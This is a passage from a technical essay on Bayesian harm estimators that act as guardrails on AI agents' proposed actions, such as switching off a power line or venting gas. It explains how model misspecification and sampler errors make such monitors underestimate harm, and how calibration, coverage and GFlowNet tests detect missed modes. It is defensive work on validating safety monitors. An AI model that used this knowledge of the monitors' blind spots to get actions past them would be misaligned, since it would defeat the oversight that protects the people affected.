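$H^*$ depends on the world, and $H_P$ on the prior, the likelihood and the data. The sampler appears in neither, so no change to it can affect the model error. The inference error does respond. Harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which means that

$$|H_P - H_Q| \le \max_{S}\,|P(S \mid D) - Q(S)|,$$

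where $S$ ranges over all sets of hypotheses and $Q(S)$ is the probability that the sampler generates a member of $S$. The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between the sampler and the target posterior. In the missed-mode case it is 0.3, the whole weight of the faulty relay. As training and exploration shrink this distance to zero, $H_Q$ approaches $H_P$ and the total error approaches the model error. This proves that better sampling cannot repair the prior.

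Drawing more hypotheses from an unchanged sampler helps even less, because it only reduces random scatter around $H_Q$. With the relay outside the prior, the standard error of an average over 1,000 draws is about 0.014 percentage points. The guardrail would receive a precise estimate of 1.3% that is nearly 59 percentage points too low.

Simulations show the same convergence on a wrong target. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019) describes experiments that fitted models to data from a different process, using either variational Bayes, a fast approximation, or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more faithful sampling method. In a model that sorts documents into topics, both methods came about equally close to the limiting exact posterior once there were 200 documents or more. That posterior belonged to the wrong model, so the more faithful method did not correct the error.

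Unlike more sampling, more data can make up for a poor prior, but, as in the reactor case, only if the prior includes the true hypothesis. Suppose the grid operator collects a second and a third set of logs, each with the same likelihood ratios between the hypotheses as the first.

| Sets of logs | Exact estimate, relay in the prior | Exact estimate, relay outside the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 1.29% |
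| 2 | 37.7% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 1.20% |

With the relay in the prior, the exact estimate rises toward 60%. Without it, the estimate falls slowly toward 1% as the posterior concentrates on spare capacity, the KL-closest remaining hypothesis. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, warn that outliers and contaminated data make the KL-closest hypothesis especially unreliable, because KL divergence is very sensitive to them. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) gives a general bound on the prediction error of a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly to a wrong prior, and the bound includes an irreducible misspecification error.

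A sampler that keeps missing the relay also produces the figures in the right-hand column, even though the exact answer is in the middle column. Its inference error grows from 17.6 points to 50.6 as the logs accumulate, while the model error falls from 41.1 points to 8.2. Improving the sampler therefore helps most when the truth is in the model class and there is plenty of data.

The two errors are separate in the algebra, but design choices often affect both. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes approximations made in choosing the prior and likelihood from those made in computing the posterior, and notes that the choices are linked. For instance, adding thousands of relay faults to the prior gives the sampler many more hypotheses to search.

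A wrong model can also make the sampler less accurate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) reports an experiment on a problem with an exact solution, estimating the two means of a Gaussian distribution. The more the data departed from the model used in training, the further the network's estimates generally were from the exact posterior. One likely reason is that the data were unlike those the network was trained on. A large inference error is therefore no evidence that the prior is sound.

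### What reweighting can reach

There is a shorter argument for some cases. Any average of harm probabilities, with weights $w_h$ that are non-negative and sum to one, lies between the lowest and the highest of them:

$$\min_h P(\text{harm} \mid a, h) \;\le\; \sum_h w_h\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h) \;\le\; \max_h P(\text{harm} \mid a, h).$$

Without the faulty-relay hypothesis, the model class contains only two hypotheses, which give harm probabilities of 1% and 2%. The estimate will therefore be between 1% and 2% whatever the sampler, the logs or the prior over those two hypotheses. Tempering, which makes the data count for less, only changes the weights, so the estimate stays in that range. Taking the worst case instead of the average gives 2%, which is still below the 5% threshold.

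As a quick check, an auditor can pick an action known to be dangerous and find the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the class assigns to it. If that probability is below the threshold, the guardrail can never reject the action, and the auditor has no reason to examine the sampler.

The range argument is of little use when the class includes even one alarming hypothesis. Suppose the designers omitted the relay hypothesis but included one, with a harm probability of 90%, in which an intruder has taken control of the grid's switches. Some reweighting of this class would give exactly 60%. But an intruder may explain the voltage dips badly, so the posterior would give 60% only by accident.

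### When the errors cancel

Such accidents do happen, because the two errors can have opposite signs. Suppose the exact posterior gives the intruder a weight of 1% and splits the other 99% between spare capacity and the weak neighbour in their usual proportion. The exact harm estimate is then 2.2%. A faulty sampler that generates the intruder in 10% of its draws raises the estimate to 10.2%, and the guardrail correctly keeps the line on. If an engineer notices the excess and repairs the sampler, the estimate falls to 2.2% and the agent switches off the line.

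Machine translation provides a well-documented example. A translation network gives every possible output a probability, and beam search looks for the most probable one while keeping only a limited number of candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search and ran it on a full English–German test set. Beam search had missed the most probable output for most sentences, even with 100 candidates, but for more than half the sentences that output was an empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the system needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work. In an experiment described in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation quality peaked at ten candidates and fell as more were kept.

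Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, found the same effect in Bayesian inference. They generated data, half around 10 and half around −10, and fitted a model that allows only one centre. With 100 observations, the exact posterior put practically all its weight near 10 and so described only half the data. Markov chain samplers have trouble crossing between clusters, which helped here because separate runs got stuck at different centres and together covered both halves. They weighted the runs by how well they predicted held-out observations, giving the runs near 10 a total weight of 0.52, and obtained much better predictions than the exact posterior did.

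If "harm" means an observation below −5, its true probability in this example is about 48%. The exact posterior gives about 2%, while a sampler with half its runs stuck at each centre gives almost exactly 48%. Letting the runs move freely between the centres would remove the inference error but lower the harm estimate to about 2%.

Better sampling can make predictions worse even when the class contains a good hypothesis. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared the averaged predictions of neural networks sampled faithfully from the posterior with those of a single network trained in the usual way. On ordinary test images, the average was over 5 percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

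Izmailov and colleagues traced the problem to inputs that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits, which are always black. The training data contain no information about the connections from these pixels, so their values in the posterior are as random as in the prior. Ordinary training, by contrast, pushes these connections to zero. When noise brightens the corner pixels, the random connections make the prediction less accurate. The researchers fixed this with new priors that hold such connections close to zero, without changing the sampling method. A harm estimator faces a similar risk whenever an agent proposes an action unlike any on record.

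If the harm estimates for known dangerous actions get worse as the sampler approaches the target posterior, the error is more likely to be in the model. *Predictive variational inference* (2024) uses the same reasoning. Its method looks for the weighting of hypotheses that predicts best, even where this departs from Bayes' rule, and treats the gap between that weighting and the exact posterior as a sign of misspecification. Going back to the old sampler would be a poor fix, because its error and the model's error are unrelated and may stop offsetting each other when the data or the proposed actions change.

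### Hypotheses that nobody has named

The membership test needs a candidate hypothesis, but not necessarily the true one. Ng makes the same allowance when diagnosing a helicopter controller that lands worse than a human pilot. The pilot's landing may not be the best possible, but scoring it still shows whether the reward function or the search for a good flight path is at fault. Likewise, if the sampler never generates a high-scoring hypothesis, perhaps one taken from another grid's incident report, it has missed a mode.

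The relay can't be scored until someone thinks of it. Other tests don't need a named candidate, because they check the sampler against simulated cases or the model class against real data. But a search for missed modes can never prove that it has found them all. Xu shows why this is true of any procedure that evaluates the posterior at finitely many points with finite precision. A narrow peak can hold almost all of the posterior weight and still be so far from those points that removing it wouldn't change the recorded values.

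## Deciding whether the true explanation is in the model class

An engineer can check a sampler against scores that a computer calculates. A prior can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of all possible explanations to compare it with. A team can still work out how its model class relates to the best explanation it knows of. *Bayesian Theory*, a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, sets out three terms for this relationship: M-closed, M-complete and M-open, where M is the set of models under consideration.

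A problem is *M-closed* if the true explanation is in the model class. It is *M-complete* (Bernardo and Smith wrote "M-completed") if the true explanation is outside the class but the analyst has a fuller *belief model* of it. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) loosely defines a belief model as one that is not known to be wrong. A problem is *M-open* if the true explanation is outside the class and the analyst has no belief model.

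### A case of each

The exploding bandit was M-closed, because the hidden string was always one of the 1,024 in the class. In an M-closed problem, the prior weight on a hypothesis is the probability that it is true. Averaging over the posterior is the right procedure, and more data will concentrate the posterior on the true hypothesis as long as the data can distinguish the hypotheses. In *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) say that few situations outside computer simulations are literally M-closed, but they think it is often reasonable to treat a problem as if it were.

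Even a complete list of hypotheses can get poor weights. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) gives the example of a model with an unknown mean and observations close to zero. Widening the prior on the mean from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 100 divides the model's posterior odds against its rivals by about ten, even though both priors are nearly flat over the range of the data. A team that puts a wide prior on the details of a dangerous hypothesis can lower that hypothesis's weight in the same way. In an M-closed problem, enough data will outweigh the factor of ten, but a guardrail may have to decide before then.

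An M-complete case could arise when an AI agent at a chemical plant proposes to vent gas near a school. The guardrail's hypotheses are simple formulas for how gas spreads in a steady wind over flat ground. The engineers know that buildings deflect the wind, and they trust a detailed airflow simulator that takes two days per run. None of the formulas is true, but a prior weight on one of them can still represent how well the engineers expect it to approximate the best available prediction.

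The engineers can use the simulator as a reference by running it on a sample of possible releases and keeping the formulas whose harm probabilities are closest to the simulator's. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, describe this as treating the reference almost as if it had generated the data, and they note that the comparison is biased because the reference did not generate them. More measurements may improve the simulator, but they will not correct a posterior over the formulas alone, which concentrates on the formula with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

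An M-open case might arise at a bank where an agent proposes to drop a security check on small transfers. The harm depends on what fraudsters invent once they notice the check is gone. The guardrail's hypotheses describe known kinds of fraud, and nobody at the bank has a believable model of the next kind. In this case, the prior weight on a hypothesis measures only how much the analyst would rely on its predictions before seeing any data.

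The analyst can compare the hypotheses by cross-validation, which means holding back some observations and checking how well each hypothesis predicts them from the rest. This uses past observations as a stand-in for future ones, so it needs some continuity between the two. Clarke and Yao warn that without a stable relationship, earlier observations may not help to predict later ones. More data will improve the ranking of the known kinds of fraud, but the analyst will learn little from it about a kind that does not exist yet.

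Researchers disagree somewhat about how badly ordinary Bayesian averaging does outside M-closed problems. Yao objects that with enough data it gives all the weight to the closest model, even when others are almost as close, and so becomes overconfident. But Piironen and Vehtari compared methods for choosing variables in regression and classification, on simulated and real data, and generally got the best predictions by averaging over all the candidate models. Choosing a single model by cross-validation often led to overfitting when data were scarce. The two findings are compatible, because averaging helps while the weight is spread over several models, but with enough data it amounts to choosing one.

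### The same terms with different meanings

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on what M-complete and M-open mean. Le and Clarke (2016) proposed one of the more divergent interpretations in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* because they wanted no problem to belong to both classes.

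| Source | M-complete | M-open |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardo and Smith, as Le and Clarke restate them | A true model exists and one can conceive of it, but not write it down or use it directly | A true model exists, but nobody can specify it |
| Vehtari and Ojanen | The analyst builds a rich model that best expresses the uncertainty | The analyst declines to build one, convinced that it would describe future data badly |
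| Yao | The truth is outside the list, but a listed model is easier to compute or explain than the belief model | The truth is outside the list, and the analyst lacks the concepts, computing power, time or expertise to specify it |
| Le and Clarke | As in Bernardo and Smith | Nobody can even conceive of a true model, so one should not assume that it exists |
| Clarke and Yao | The analyst has formulated a belief model but cannot or will not use it | The analyst has not formulated a belief model |

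Others use the term M-open more broadly. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, applies it to every class that lacks the true model, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, applies it to any analysis with a model known to be wrong. Under either definition, the gas formulas would be M-open whether or not a simulator is available. A team that describes its setting as M-open may therefore mean that it has no better model, or only that it isn't using one.

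The definition of M-closed varies too, and the difference matters more for safety. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) calls a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list. *Frequentist Oracle Properties* requires only that the analyst believe it is. A reactor team that lists only a stable reaction and an ageing pump, and is sure there are no other possibilities, has an M-closed problem by the second definition even if a contaminant is causing the pressure spikes. The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues require the true model to actually be on the list.

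### What a weight on a false model can mean

Outside M-closed problems, analysts routinely give positive prior probabilities to hypotheses they believe to be false. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, shows that this contradicts the axioms of probability. If the analyst's background knowledge implies that a hypothesis is false, the statement "this hypothesis is false" has a probability of one, so the hypothesis itself has a probability of zero. But if analysts obeyed the axioms, every hypothesis in the model class would have a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

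Vassend gives the example of a formula that predicts a tropical storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure. The formula relies on physically impossible simplifications, so it is false for any parameter values, but meteorologists still estimate its parameters. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) concludes that outside M-closed problems, a statement such as "this model has probability 0.3" makes no sense.

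One reply is that the weights measure usefulness. Steel treats the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that generated the data. Vassend sees a problem with the most obvious version of this idea. The statement "This formula is the best on the list" does not itself assign probabilities to gas measurements, so it has no likelihood to multiply by the prior.

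Vassend therefore still assigns the probability to the formula, but interprets it as the probability that this formula is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. Another reading, which Vassend takes from Jan Sprenger, is counterfactual and treats it as the probability the formula would have if one of the formulas were true. Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent. A reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), accepts the basic intuition but holds that the technical details need correction.

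For a harm estimator, "closest to the truth" is ambiguous, because the hypothesis closest in KL divergence may not be the one that best predicts harm. One formula could fit thousands of readings from open fields better than any other, yet be the least accurate behind a row of buildings.

Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, avoid the puzzle by treating a model as an action the analyst can take instead of a possible state of the world. The analyst chooses the model weights that should give the best predictions, without having to believe that any of the models is true. Clyde and Iversen combined two incompatible models of data from a case-control study, which compares people with a disease to people without it. The combination predicted more accurately than either model alone.

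In Yao's account, a model's posterior probability is the expected reward for picking it when the reward is one for the true model and zero for any other. If every model on the list is false, every choice gets a reward of zero, so the analyst needs to reward something else, such as accurate predictions.

If we accept this reply, a weight of 0.3 on the faulty relay is no longer evidence that the relay is faulty. The harm bounds also no longer apply, because they rely on the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. Le and Clarke allow weights that are negative or do not sum to one, since this can improve predictions, but a harm estimate built from such weights could fall below zero or rise above one. They prove that cross-validation approximates the expected loss in M-complete problems as data accumulate. They have no such proof for M-open problems, because without a true distribution the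 approximation has nothing to converge to.

Jewson reviews another reply, which defines the posterior by optimization. The posterior is the distribution of weight over the hypotheses that best balances fitting the data with staying close to the prior. This calculation doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, and its result is as valid as the chosen measures of fit and closeness. Vassend objects that in related proposals, the prior is the probability that a hypothesis is closest to the truth, but the likelihood is calculated as if the hypothesis were true. This seems to be an objection to interpreting the posterior as a probability of truth, not to the optimization.

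If the model is wrong, a 95% posterior interval may not contain even the best-fitting parameter value 95% of the time, as Jewson notes. Similarly, actions with an estimated 5% chance of harm may not cause harm one time in twenty. Whichever of the three replies it accepts, a team setting a guardrail's threshold has to compare its estimates with outcomes to establish whether they match how often harm occurs.

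### Questions that settle the classification

If someone can write down a fuller model and believes it, the problem is not M-closed. If nobody can, the problem may be M-closed or M-open, and calling it M-closed requires a positive reason to think the list of models is exhaustive, such as having built the simulation oneself. Assigning priors to the models does not show that the list is exhaustive. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) observes that standard software for Bayesian model averaging typically spreads the prior evenly over the listed models by default, on the assumption that one of them is true.

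If the team has enough compute for the fuller model, they can add it to the class. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this extending the conversation, and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) points out that it leaves the odds among the old models unchanged. In the power-grid example, spare capacity is 2.5 times as probable as a weak neighbour both before and after the engineers add the faulty relay, so they need to score only the new hypothesis.

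*Can the team simulate it?* If a model takes two days to run, the team can't use it to check every action, but can use it as a reference for the few that matter most. Some models are easy to describe but impossible to run, such as one that follows every gas molecule. Le and Clarke would call a problem with such a model M-complete, while Yao would call it M-open. In practice, the team can use only M-open procedures.

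*Does it change the harm estimate?* Suppose the gas formulas give a 2% probability that venting will harm someone at the school, and the simulator gives 12%. If the guardrail's threshold is 5%, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of it, so the guardrail cannot rely on the formulas for this action. If the wind were blowing away from the school, both might give less than 1%, and the formulas would be good enough even though they are false. That agreement is reassuring only as far as the engineers trust the simulator, and Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

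The effect of a fuller model class is hard to guess without doing the calculation. Steel describes a study by Steven Durlauf and colleagues of whether capital punishment deters murder. They varied four modelling choices, which produced just 20 models. Across those models, the estimated effect of one execution ranged from about 64 additional deaths to 21 lives saved.

### Why the answer depends on the analyst and the query

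Whether a class contains the truth is a fact about the world, but whether a problem is M-complete or M-open depends on what someone has formulated. Clarke and Yao note that one analyst may have a belief model where another has none. A second plant with the same tanks and formulas but no simulator has an M-open problem, although the gas behaves the same way. The bank could make its problem M-complete by hiring a fraud expert to write down a credible model, even if the fraudsters' behavior stayed the same.

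Clarke and Yao also write that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often yields a biased predictor based on a wrong model, and that treating an M-open problem as M-complete can mean approximating a "true" model that does not exist.

The answer can also differ between two queries to the same guardrail. Vehtari and Ojanen allow an analyst to take one view of how an outcome depends on its circumstances and another of the circumstances themselves. With $x$ for the circumstances, the harm probability of an action splits accordingly:

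$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_x P(x \mid a, D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, x, D).$$

Suppose the relay on the power grid has a dial with four positions, the model class has a hypothesis for each, and the physics of the circuit is well understood. The query "Will the relay disconnect its line if the load reaches 900 amperes?" is then effectively M-closed, because it specifies the load $x$. Answering "Will switching off the other line cause a blackout during next summer's heat waves?" also requires the probability of each load, which depends on how millions of customers will behave. If nobody has a credible model of that behaviour, this query is M-open.

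An engineer can treat the two parts separately only if errors in one do not affect the weights in the other. Separate parameters with independent priors guarantee this, because the posterior then splits into two independent factors. If the parts share parameters, a poor model of customers can distort the inference about the relay. For example, a surge in demand that the customer model cannot explain may shift posterior weight to the wrong dial position.

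## Testing the sampler against its own posterior

The sampler can fail to reproduce the target posterior whether or not the truth is in the model class, so it needs a separate check. The membership test works only if someone can name a high-scoring hypothesis. Simulation removes that requirement because a computer can pick a hypothesis at random from the prior, generate artificial data from it and give the sampler only the data. The engineer knows which hypothesis produced the data and can repeat this thousands of times.

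### Simulation-based calibration

One simulation reveals little. Even an exact 95% interval leaves out the true value one time in twenty, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for a single parameter value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a procedure that looks at the pattern over many simulations:

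1. Draw a hypothesis $\tilde h$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $D$ from $\tilde h$.
3. Run the sampler on $D$ to get $L$ hypotheses.
4. Calculate a *test quantity*, such as the harm probability of some action, for $\tilde h$ and for each of the $L$ draws. The number of draws with a lower value than $\tilde h$ is its *rank*, which lies between 0 and $L$.
5. Repeat $N$ times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

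If the sampler is exact, all ranks are equally likely. The reason is that one can factor the joint probability of a hypothesis and a dataset in two ways:

$$P(\tilde h)\,P(D \mid \tilde h) = P(D)\,P(\tilde h \mid D).$$

The left side describes drawing a hypothesis and then data, as the simulation does. The right side describes the same joint distribution, but with the data drawn first and the hypothesis then drawn from the posterior for that dataset. Given $D$, $\tilde h$ is therefore a draw from the target posterior. An exact sampler adds $L$ more independent draws from the same posterior. All $L+1$ draws are interchangeable, so when we sort them by the test quantity, $\tilde h$ has probability $1/(L+1)$ of landing in any given place.

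The reactor model has only three hypotheses, so many draws will have exactly the same harm probability as $\tilde h$, and the ranking needs a rule for ties. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, pick the rank at random from the tied positions, which keeps the ranks uniform and makes the test valid for discrete hypotheses.

The histogram's shape suggests what is wrong. If the sampler's posteriors are too narrow, $\tilde h$ lands outside the draws too often and the histogram looks like a ∪. Posteriors that are too wide produce a ∩. A slope indicates bias. For example, draws that are too low give $\tilde h$ too many high ranks, so the histogram rises to the right. For a harm estimator, an excess of high ranks for the harm probability is the most worrying pattern, because it means the sampler is generating hypotheses that predict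 too little harm.

Talts and colleagues recommend an average of about 20 simulations per histogram bar and a shaded band that shows how much the bars normally vary when the histogram is uniform. Small faults are easier to see in a cumulative plot. When Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximation method, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, all the bars from 1,000 simulations stayed within the band, but the cumulative plot showed a slight excess of low ranks.

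An uneven histogram may come from a fault in the simulator, in the code that scores hypotheses or in the sampler, and the engineer has to find out which. Talts and colleagues produced a clear ∪ shape by simulating data with a prior ten times as wide as the one in the fitted model. That mismatch would produce the same shape even with an exact sampler.

### What to rank

A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior can pass this test. If the test quantity depends only on the hypothesis, $\tilde h$ and the $L$ draws all come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. The harm probability of a fixed action is such a quantity. In the reactor case, this sampler would pass the test on harm probability but estimate that probability as 0.06 instead of 0.23.

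Ranking hypotheses by their likelihood exposes a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior. Because $\tilde h$ generated the data, it usually explains them better than those draws do, so its rank is too high too often. Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. Ranking by likelihood revealed the fault after a few simulations, while ranking by the parameters themselves kept missing it.

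They also tested samplers that ignored a single observation. With three observations, ranking by the likelihood of all the data revealed the fault reliably after about 20 simulations. With twenty observations, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, but ranking by the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. An engineer who suspects that the reactor's sampler ignores one pressure sensor should therefore rank by the likelihood of that sensor's readings.

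Other quantities are sometimes more sensitive to an error than the likelihood. In a case that Modrák and colleagues adapted from a user forum, an exponent in a formula was off by one. Ranking by the first parameter or the prior density revealed the error quickly, while ranking by the likelihood revealed it slowly. They recommend ranking by the individual parameters, the likelihood and a few quantities suited to the model's purpose. For a harm estimator, these should include the harm probabilities of several actions, some of them known to be dangerous. The list should stay short, because twenty independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

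Modrák and colleagues also prove that dividing a hypothesis's exact posterior probability by the probability that the sampler gives it produces a quantity that can detect any error. They call this ratio impractical because it requires the exact posterior, but the importance weight produces the same ranks without it. The weight leaves out only the unknown denominator of Bayes' rule, which doesn't affect the ranks because they only compare hypotheses for the same dataset, where the denominator is constant. An engineer can use the weight whenever both the likelihood and the sampler's probability can be computed.

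In the power-grid case, the importance weights looked perfect although the sampler had missed the faulty relay, because the engineer calculated weights only for hypotheses the sampler had generated. Simulation-based calibration draws one of the weighted hypotheses from the prior, so it can be one the sampler misses. On the reactor's twenty runs, the stable reaction and the ageing pump each have a weight of 0.019 under a sampler that misses the contaminant. If that sampler has a one-in-a-million probability of generating the contaminant, the contaminant's weight is 6,000.

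### How rare a mode the test can find

Suppose the reactor's sampler never generates the contaminant but is otherwise exact, and an engineer runs 1,000 simulations with 99 draws each. An exact sampler would put about 10 simulations in each of the 100 ranks. The contaminant has a prior of 0.05, so about 50 simulations start from it. Its harm probability of 0.90 is higher than that of any draw, so these simulations all have rank 99. They raise the last bar of the histogram to about 60, which is easy to notice.

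The test can work only if at least one draw from the prior lands in the missed mode. If the mode has prior weight $w$, the probability of this in $N$ simulations is $1-(1-w)^N$.

| Prior weight of the mode | Chance that 100 simulations include it | Simulations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

Roughly $3/w$ simulations are needed. If the prior halves with each additional bit of length, a hypothesis 40 bits longer than its rival would need more than three trillion.

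The test can also draw parameters from a missed mode without revealing that the sampler missed it. With 30,000 simulations and 99 draws in each, every bar of the rank histogram has a height of about 300 and varies by about 17 through chance. A missed mode with a prior weight of 1 in 10,000 adds about three simulations to the last bar, too few to detect. With 29,999 draws per simulation, an exact sampler puts an average of one simulation in each rank, and the missed mode raises the last one to about four. An exact sampler would put four or more there only 2% of the time. Modrák and colleagues likewise expect the best sensitivity for a given amount of computing when the numbers of simulations and draws are of the same order of magnitude. With importance weights, a single simulation from the missed mode can be enough, because an exact sampler's weights are all equal and one enormous weight stands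 out.

A mode that is rare under the prior can still dominate the posterior for the observed data. Suppose the faulty relay on the power grid has a prior of 1 in 10,000, with the rest split two to one between spare capacity and the weak neighbour. After seven sets of logs with the same likelihood ratios as before, the relay has 52% of the posterior weight. The exact harm estimate is then 31%, but a sampler that misses the relay gives 1.1%. There is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 simulations from the prior starts from the relay, in which case the histogram would show no sign of the problem.

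If someone has thought of the relay, the engineer can start every simulation from it. The ranks are then no longer uniform, even for an exact sampler, but the membership test still works on each simulated dataset.

### Calibration around the observed data

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, start the simulations from the posterior for the real data. They draw a hypothesis with the sampler, simulate a new dataset from it, run the sampler again on the real and simulated data together, and rank the original hypothesis among the new draws. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior for the real data is the prior for the simulated data, so an exact sampler again produces uniform ranks. Starting from the posterior concentrates the simulations on the hypotheses that matter for the decision.

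The original version can miss a fault that affects only a small region of the prior, or errors in two regions that cancel. One case study tested two mathematically equivalent forms of a model of 50 groups with five observations each. With 500 simulations from the prior, both forms looked sound. With 500 simulations around each of two specific datasets, one form failed on the first dataset and the other failed on the second.

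The reverse happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, fitted to fur-trade records from 1900 to 1920. Simulations from the prior indicated a fault, but it came from parameter combinations that the records had made implausible. Simulations from the posterior showed that the sampler was well calibrated around those records. Running 500 of them took 2.5 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for 250 from the prior.

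In the third case, Säilynoja and colleagues tested amortized samplers. They trained one network for each of two models of human decision-making that combine people's choices and reaction times with brain measurements. Both networks passed the check when the simulations came from the prior. When the simulations came from the posterior for each of two real datasets, one network was badly miscalibrated both times for the average time the brain takes to encode an image. A trained network needs only seconds for all the repeated runs in this check.

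Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the sampler. A sampler that always misses a mode can still pass, because the check draws its starting hypotheses from the sampler itself. If the sampler never generates the faulty relay, the check never simulates data from one. They consider it very unlikely that a biased sampler would stay consistent as data are added, but a permanently missed mode has this effect. If the sampler always omits the relay and is otherwise accurate, it behaves like an exact sampler for a prior that excludes the relay, and its ranks are uniform. The check can reveal wrong weights among the hypotheses the sampler generates, but not a hypothesis it always omits.

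An alternative is to simulate from the full prior and keep only the datasets that resemble the real one. Modrák and colleagues prove that an exact sampler's ranks are uniform within any such subset. They found splitting the simulations this way generally impractical, because each part contains too few, but they make an exception for cases where only one kind of data matters. A guardrail about to decide on a real action is such a case. About 52% of the simulated logs that closely match the real ones would come from the faulty relay, in line with its posterior weight. Engineers could simulate millions of logs and run the sampler only on the matches. If the logs are detailed, almost none will match, so engineers would have to compare a few summary features, such as the number of voltage dips.

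### Coverage and classifier tests

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, used a different summary of the same kind of simulations. For each simulated dataset $D_i$, take the smallest set $C(D_i)$ of hypotheses that holds 95% of the sampler's weight. The *expected coverage* is the share of simulations in which this set contains the hypothesis $\tilde h_i$ that generated the data:

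$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\tilde h_i \in C(D_i)\right].$$

They call a sampler conservative if its coverage is at least 95%, and overconfident if the coverage is lower. On seven problems, from a toy example to gravitational waves, they found that every method they tested could be overconfident. Averaging several separately trained networks raised the coverage on average.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that an underconfident posterior does much less damage than an overconfident one. That is reasonable for a physicist trying to rule out values of a constant, because a posterior that is too wide only fails to exclude some wrong values. It does not apply to a harm estimate, which is an average, because the extra width may consist of harmless hypotheses that lower the estimate. The sampler that returns the prior has exactly the right coverage, as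 Hermans and colleagues acknowledge, but its estimate in the reactor case is 0.06, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action.

Coverage is also insensitive to rare modes. If an otherwise exact sampler misses a mode with a prior weight of 1 in 10,000, its coverage falls from 95% to 94.99%.

A *classifier two-sample test* compares the sampler with the posterior. Engineers train a classifier to distinguish the sampler's draws from exact ones and measure how often it ranks a random exact draw above a random draw from the sampler. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means they do not overlap. If the reactor's sampler misses the contaminant, the classifier can recognize 24% of the exact draws but cannot distinguish the rest from the sampler's draws, so the score is 0.62. For the relay with a posterior weight of 52%, the score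 is 0.76, even though its prior is only 1 in 10,000.

This test needs exact draws, which are usually available only for small model classes. A simulation does supply one, since $\tilde h$ is an exact posterior draw for its own dataset, but a classifier trained on such pairs will again rarely encounter a mode with a small prior. The score also doesn't show whether an approximation is overconfident or conservative. Hermans and colleagues show one of each, and both score 0.7.

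### Checks for generative flow networks

A GFlowNet, which builds each hypothesis step by step, has a useful property for testing: engineers can estimate its probability of generating any given hypothesis, even one that has never come up. The probability of one building sequence $\tau$ is the product of its step probabilities, $p_F(\tau)$, and the probability of the hypothesis is the sum over all sequences that lead to it. If there are too many to add up, one can start from the finished hypothesis and take it apart at random, with probabilities $p_B$, and average over the resulting sequences:

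$$Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_B(\cdot \mid h)}\!\left[\frac{p_F(\tau)}{p_B(\tau \mid h)}\right].$$

*Avoid What You Know* (2026) multiplies this estimate by the network's learned value for the sum of all scores. The result is the score the network implicitly gives the hypothesis. Engineers can compare this with the hypothesis's actual score, which is its prior times its likelihood. In the original power-grid example, the faulty relay's actual score is 0.36. If its implied score were close to zero, engineers could tell without counting draws that the network had missed it.

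da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, turned this into a test that needs no suspect. *Flow consistency in subgraphs* takes random small sets of hypotheses. Within each set, it rescales both the scores and the network's probabilities so that they sum to one, and then calculates the total variation distance between them. The result is the average over many sets.

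For a sampler that misses the faulty relay, the three possible pairs give the following:

| Pair | Correct split | Sampler's split | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, weak neighbour | 0.71 to 0.29 | 0.71 to 0.29 | 0 |
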